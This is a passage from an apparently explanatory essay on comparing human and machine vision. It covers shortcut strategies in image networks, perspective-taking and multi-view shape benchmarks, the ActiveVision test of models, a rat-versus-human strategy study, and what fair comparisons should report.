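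The remaining disagreement is about efficiency. Firestone mentions this solution in a footnote and calls it inefficient brute force. With only 1,000 examples, ResNet-50 also did worse on same-different problems than on problems about spatial arrangement. Funke and colleagues reply that people bring a lifetime of visual experience to their six examples, so nobody knows how many a person would need without it. The same objection applies to the block task.

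### How a near-perfect score can mislead

Funke and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which a high score suggests an ability the machine lacks. They trained ResNet-50 to tell whether an image contained a closed outline among scattered line segments. People are thought to do this by following the line all the way round. The network scored 99.95%, and people scored 88.4% on images made the same way.

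The researchers then tested the network on 15 variations without further training. It did well on some, such as outlines with more sides, but its score fell almost to chance when they changed the thickness or colour of the lines. People who saw white lines instead of black ones scored 90.5%.

To find out how a network could succeed without following the outline, Funke and colleagues trained BagNet-33, which adds up evidence from patches of only 33 × 33 pixels. It still reached almost 90% accuracy, using a clue that the designers had not noticed. The loose segments in the training images were all longer than a patch, so a short line with a free end could only belong to an open outline.

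When the researchers added short loose segments that hid this clue, ResNet-50 still did well but BagNet-33 did not, so ResNet-50 probably relied on something else. The experiment shows that the task has a shortcut and that ResNet-50's method is fragile, but it does not show what that method is.

### Predicting people without seeing as they do

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue that agreement with human behaviour is often no better than accuracy as evidence of a human-like method. They distinguish prediction-based experiments, which score a model on how well it predicts human responses to a varied set of images, from controlled experiments, which change one feature at a time to test whether it matters.

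Their main example is Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. In natural photographs, useful features tend to occur together. Faces, for instance, resemble each other in colour and texture as well as shape. A network that relies on texture can therefore predict the responses of a person who relies on shape. One study in Brain-Score separated such features, partly by comparing photographs with line drawings, but the benchmark averages over all the conditions and so discards this information.

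In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, a reply to Bowers and colleagues, Linsley and Serre (2023) give evidence that people and neural networks can use different features to recognize the same object. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the parts of a picture that helped to identify the object. They marked the head of a hare, while a widely used type of network relied on background features such as the grass. Such a network should do well on ordinary photographs of hares but could fail on a hare indoors.

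Linsley and Serre found that as networks became more accurate, the features they used had begun to look less like the ones people use. They blame the training data and objectives more than the networks' design, because adding the human markings from ClickMe to the training data made networks rely on more human-like features. A closer match to human markings is to be expected from networks trained on them. It shows that networks can learn to use these features, but not that they process them as people do.

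Other replies published with the article defend neural networks on different grounds. Golan, Taylor and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, point out that networks perform visual tasks and make testable predictions for any image, so researchers can use them in laboratory experiments as well as with natural scenes. If networks are a language for stating hypotheses, one network's failure is evidence against the hypothesis it expresses, not against the approach. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) see neural networks as a general modelling framework that can cover many abilities without neglecting individual psychological findings.

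Two replies to Bowers and colleagues propose changing what researchers test. Slagter (2023) wants models that treat perception as an active process guided by what the observer already knows or wants. *Thinking beyond the ventral stream* (2023) recommends tasks closer to the problems vision evolved to solve, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled action. The block task partly meets these recommendations. But even in an active task, an agent and a person may both find large objects difficult for different reasons, which is the problem Bowers and colleagues describe.

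Most of these replies accept that current networks fall short, and they disagree mainly about the remedy. Golan and colleagues' position is compatible with the demand for controlled experiments, since a hypothesis stated as a network still needs a test that could prove it wrong.

### Can the camera see the ball?

In *The 3D-PC*, Linsley, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built a test from images of realistic scenes, each containing a green camera and a red ball. One task asks which of the two is closer to the viewer. Another, called VPT-basic, asks whether the ball is visible from the green camera's position. Psychologists call this ability visual perspective taking and think people do it by estimating the line of sight between the two objects.

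The researchers tested 327 networks on the same 94 images they used to test people. For most networks, they first trained a simple classifier on features the network had already learned. They then retrained more than 300 networks on the tasks themselves, using up to 7,480 images of other scenes. People saw 20 practice examples and had three seconds to judge each test image.

A third task, VPT-Strategy, tests how the observer reaches the answer. The viewer's position stays fixed while the green camera and the ball move across the scene in small steps, passing behind an object that temporarily blocks the view between them. An observer who estimates the line of sight should have little trouble, but one who relies on where the two objects usually appear, or how large they look, may fail.

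| Task | People | Networks with features unchanged | Retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is closer? | 74.7% | Three beat people | 97% beat people |
| VPT-basic | 86.8% | Best: 53.8% | Four matched people |
| VPT-Strategy | 87% | – | Best: 66% |

People were equally accurate on both perspective tasks, but networks that had come close to human accuracy on VPT-basic did far worse on VPT-Strategy. The paper's summary says that they dropped to chance. The best score of 66% seems to conflict with this, but it is only weak evidence that any network could do the task, because VPT-Strategy has only 100 images and the best of 300 networks guessing independently would typically score about 64%.

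The result is strong evidence that the networks' accuracy would not last under changed conditions. Linsley and colleagues also conclude that the networks do not estimate lines of sight. Heat maps of the pixels that influenced each decision partly support this conclusion, because they show that the networks had located the camera and the ball. The networks therefore failed at using that information, but the researchers could not determine exactly how the networks used it.

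This comparison has little human data. Twenty people took VPT-basic, but only three took VPT-Strategy, and their 87% score does not prove that they used the line of sight. Three commercial vision-language models (GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3) scored 50% to 52% on VPT-basic, but these were early versions, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

### Learning shape from several views

Networks trained on several views of a scene have done much better at judging 3D shape. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa tested VGGT, a network that receives photographs of a scene taken from different places. Without any built-in rules of geometry, it learns to predict where each camera was, how far away each visible point is and how reliable its estimates are.

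In the test, observers saw two pictures of one object from different viewpoints and one picture of another object, and had to pick the odd one out. The objects included chairs, cars and abstract shapes. VGGT was not trained on this task and does not output an answer to it, so the researchers ran it on the pictures two at a time and recorded the confidence scores for its depth estimates. Two views of the same object should fit together and score high, so they counted the picture whose pairs scored lowest as the model's choice.

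On a scale where chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2, the image network that supplies VGGT's input, scored 28.5% on its own. The gap between the two networks fits Linsley and Serre's argument that better data and objectives can make networks see more as people do. They had suggested generating training data from 3D scenes.

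People and VGGT also tended to do worse on the same trials. The researchers sorted the trials into 30 groups by how clearly VGGT's confidence separated the matching pair from the others. People answered 63.0% of trials correctly in the least clear group and 92.5% in the clearest, and the correlation across groups was 0.83. VGGT processes images in 24 successive layers, and people took longer on trials where the correct answer emerged in a later layer, with their average time rising from about 3.2 to 4.2 seconds.

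Group averages make such relationships look tighter than they are for single trials. After accounting for VGGT's confidence, the correlation between layer and response time was 0.159, so the layer explained only about 2.5% of the remaining variation. It is also weaker evidence of similarity if the model and people find the same trials difficult than if they make the same mistakes, because almost any method of comparing two views will have more trouble when the views differ greatly.

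The researchers similarly suggest that the match with human response times may come from the demands of the task rather than a shared method. People move their eyes and gather information over several seconds, while VGGT processes each pair in a single pass and has no fovea.

Bowers and colleagues would class this result as prediction-based. It is strong evidence that VGGT is as accurate as people and, because VGGT had not practised the task, that its ability carries over to new objects. A controlled test would vary one thing at a time, for example making the odd object a mirror image or giving all the objects the same texture. VPT-Strategy would be another useful test for VGGT.

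### An exam that needs more than a glance

VGGT was given its views instead of choosing them. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a benchmark of 17 tasks that people solve by looking repeatedly at one picture. Some tasks require counting things scattered over the picture, such as separate patches of grassland. Others require following a path, such as a tangled rope, and naming the points along it. The rest require comparing details in different places, such as finding every fabric patch with the same outline as a template.

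The designers generated the positions, shapes and paths at random so that no short description of the picture would contain the answer. They then used an image generator to make the drawings look like photographs. Each task has five pictures, for a total of 85, and only exactly correct answers count.

| Observer | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 96.1% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
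| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.2% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.7% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |

People needed about half a minute per picture. More reasoning hardly helped the models. Raising GPT-5.5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting increased its score from 2.4% to 10.6% and made each answer almost 100 times as expensive. These scores describe the field in mid-2026, and companies have released newer models since then.

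Models undercounted, and the shortfall grew with the true number. In two tasks that involved identifying which parts of two panels differed, GPT-5.5 at its medium and higher settings missed every real difference and raised no false alarms, because it nearly always answered that nothing had changed, a response bias toward "same".

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models lack active observation, by which they mean returning to the image to form and test hypotheses. The scores fit this conclusion but do not establish it, since the exam does not record where a model "looks". In tasks that require an ordered list of points along a path, models usually went wrong in the first one or two steps. An observer who saw the path clearly but soon lost track of it should get further than that, so difficulty in seeing fine detail may explain part of the failure.

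The results with tools raise a question about fairness in Firestone's sense. When models could write and run programs to analyse the picture, Claude Fable 5 rose from near the bottom of the table to the top. Zhang and colleagues present this as computation substituting for sight, and note that the models often failed to notice when their programs had gone wrong. But the models also viewed about 20 images per problem on average, including enlarged sections. People could look again as often as they liked, so a model that can enlarge parts of the picture is in some ways the fairer comparison. Letting models crop and enlarge pictures, but run no other analysis, would show how much of the gain comes from looking again.

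### Rats use other cues too

Animals, like machines, can succeed at a task in unfamiliar ways. In *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans* (2023), Schnell, Leemans and colleagues taught 11 rats and 45 people to choose between two computer-drawn objects. The correct object had a concave body with three spheres in a level row, while the wrong one had a convex body with the spheres on a slant. The researchers then rotated, moved or resized the objects, or changed the lighting.

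Rats reached 80% accuracy on the original pair and averaged 62.3% on the new images, which was above chance. People averaged 94.3%. If rats and people used the same features, they should find the same pairs hard, but the correlation between their performance across the 287 pairs of test images was only 0.18. Because both sets of measurements were noisy, even identical underlying patterns would have given a correlation of about 0.60. Correcting for the noise raises the correlation to 0.18 / 0.60 = 0.30, which is still low.

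The correct object in the original pair was also darker than the other one. Across the test images, brightness differences correlated at 0.39 with rats' accuracy and −0.12 with people's. The rats didn't rely only on brightness, because in training they still beat chance on pairs where the wrong object was darker.

Schnell and colleagues then used a neural network to select pairs that would separate simple from complex strategies. Some pairs were easy for the network's early layers, which respond to simple features, but hard for its later layers, and others were the reverse. Rats did better on the pairs that suited the early layers (64.8% against 56.5%), and people did better on the pairs that suited the later layers.

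The journal's editors found the evidence for different strategies convincing but noted that rats' poorer eyesight might explain part of the difference. Firestone's approach suggests testing this by showing people the same images blurred to a rat's level of detail. If people then struggled with the same pairs that rats do, much of the difference would come from eyesight. The study also shows how a controlled choice of images can reveal a strategy without tracking the observer's gaze.

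### When does an unhuman strategy matter?

A strategy that depends on a few favourable conditions may fail if those conditions change. The block-task agents were 98.1% accurate, but their preferred positions were available in every trial, so this score does not show how well they would perform without them. The outline detector and the retrained networks in *The 3D-PC* also had high scores, which fell when researchers changed the images.

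But the risk comes from a narrow strategy, and a strategy can differ from a person's without being narrow. A camera fixed above a conveyor belt sees every pair of parts from the same place. If a system makes fewer errors there than a human inspector, it doesn't matter that a person would have picked up the parts and turned them. The buyer should test how the system copes with dirt, poor lighting or a knocked camera, and can do so without knowing anything about human vision.

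Human behaviour is an imperfect standard because people often look at one place when another would be more informative. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring animals and machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Comparing machines with real participants guards against this only if the researchers report people's errors as carefully as the machines' errors.

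Differences between a person and a machine can help when both check the same thing. Suppose a person is right on 94% of same-different trials and a machine on 96%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 0.06 × 0.04 = 0.24% of trials. They disagree on about 9.5%, and rechecking those trials could catch nearly all the mistakes. If the machine erred only where the person did, both would be wrong on 4% of trials, and comparing their answers would not reveal those errors.

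A machine's similarity to people matters more when it has to model a person or predict what they will do. A psychologist who uses a network to explain human vision needs it to work as people do, or the explanation is wrong even if the network predicts well. Linsley and colleagues expect future AI assistants to need perspective taking to anticipate what people will do. An assistant that judges what a driver can see from the apparent size of nearby objects could be wrong when something unusual blocks the driver's view. Even here, the assistant only needs to be right about what the driver can see, and it could work that out from exact geometry that no person calculates.

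### What a fair comparison should report

Readers can judge a human-level score only if they know what each observer was shown and could do. For the block task, this includes the resolution of the images, the number of available positions, whether looking or moving was penalized, and who aimed the camera. If the conditions differ, researchers can also test people under the machine's restrictions. For example, they could let people choose from the agent's 24 views on a screen and count how many they request. This would show how much of the difference between five looks and 92 fixations comes from the set-up.

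A report should describe prior experience in the same detail. For the machine, it should state how many examples it was given, whether the test objects were among them and whether it had trained on other images first. For people, it should describe the practice trials, the instructions and any feedback, and state how many people took part and how much they varied. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) covers the human side of such studies. The human results in ActiveVision and VPT-Strategy each come from three people, which is enough to show that a task is possible for humans but not to measure how well people in general do it.

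Results for each condition matter more than the average. A report on a same-different task should give separate results for "same" and "different" pairs to show any response bias. It should also list failed training runs.

To claim that a machine and a person use the same strategy, researchers need to compare the order in which they look at things, their errors on individual trials, and how they respond to at least one intervention, such as removing a view. They also need to compare people with one another on the same measures. Without this evidence, researchers can still claim equal accuracy, but they should not say the machine sees like a person.

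The report should include trials from viewpoints the machine never saw in training, and give its accuracy at each distance from the training viewpoints. A machine that has learned the shapes of the objects should lose accuracy gradually as the views become less familiar, and mostly where the new view hides something important. One that has memorised images may fail after a small shift of the camera, even when every block is still visible.
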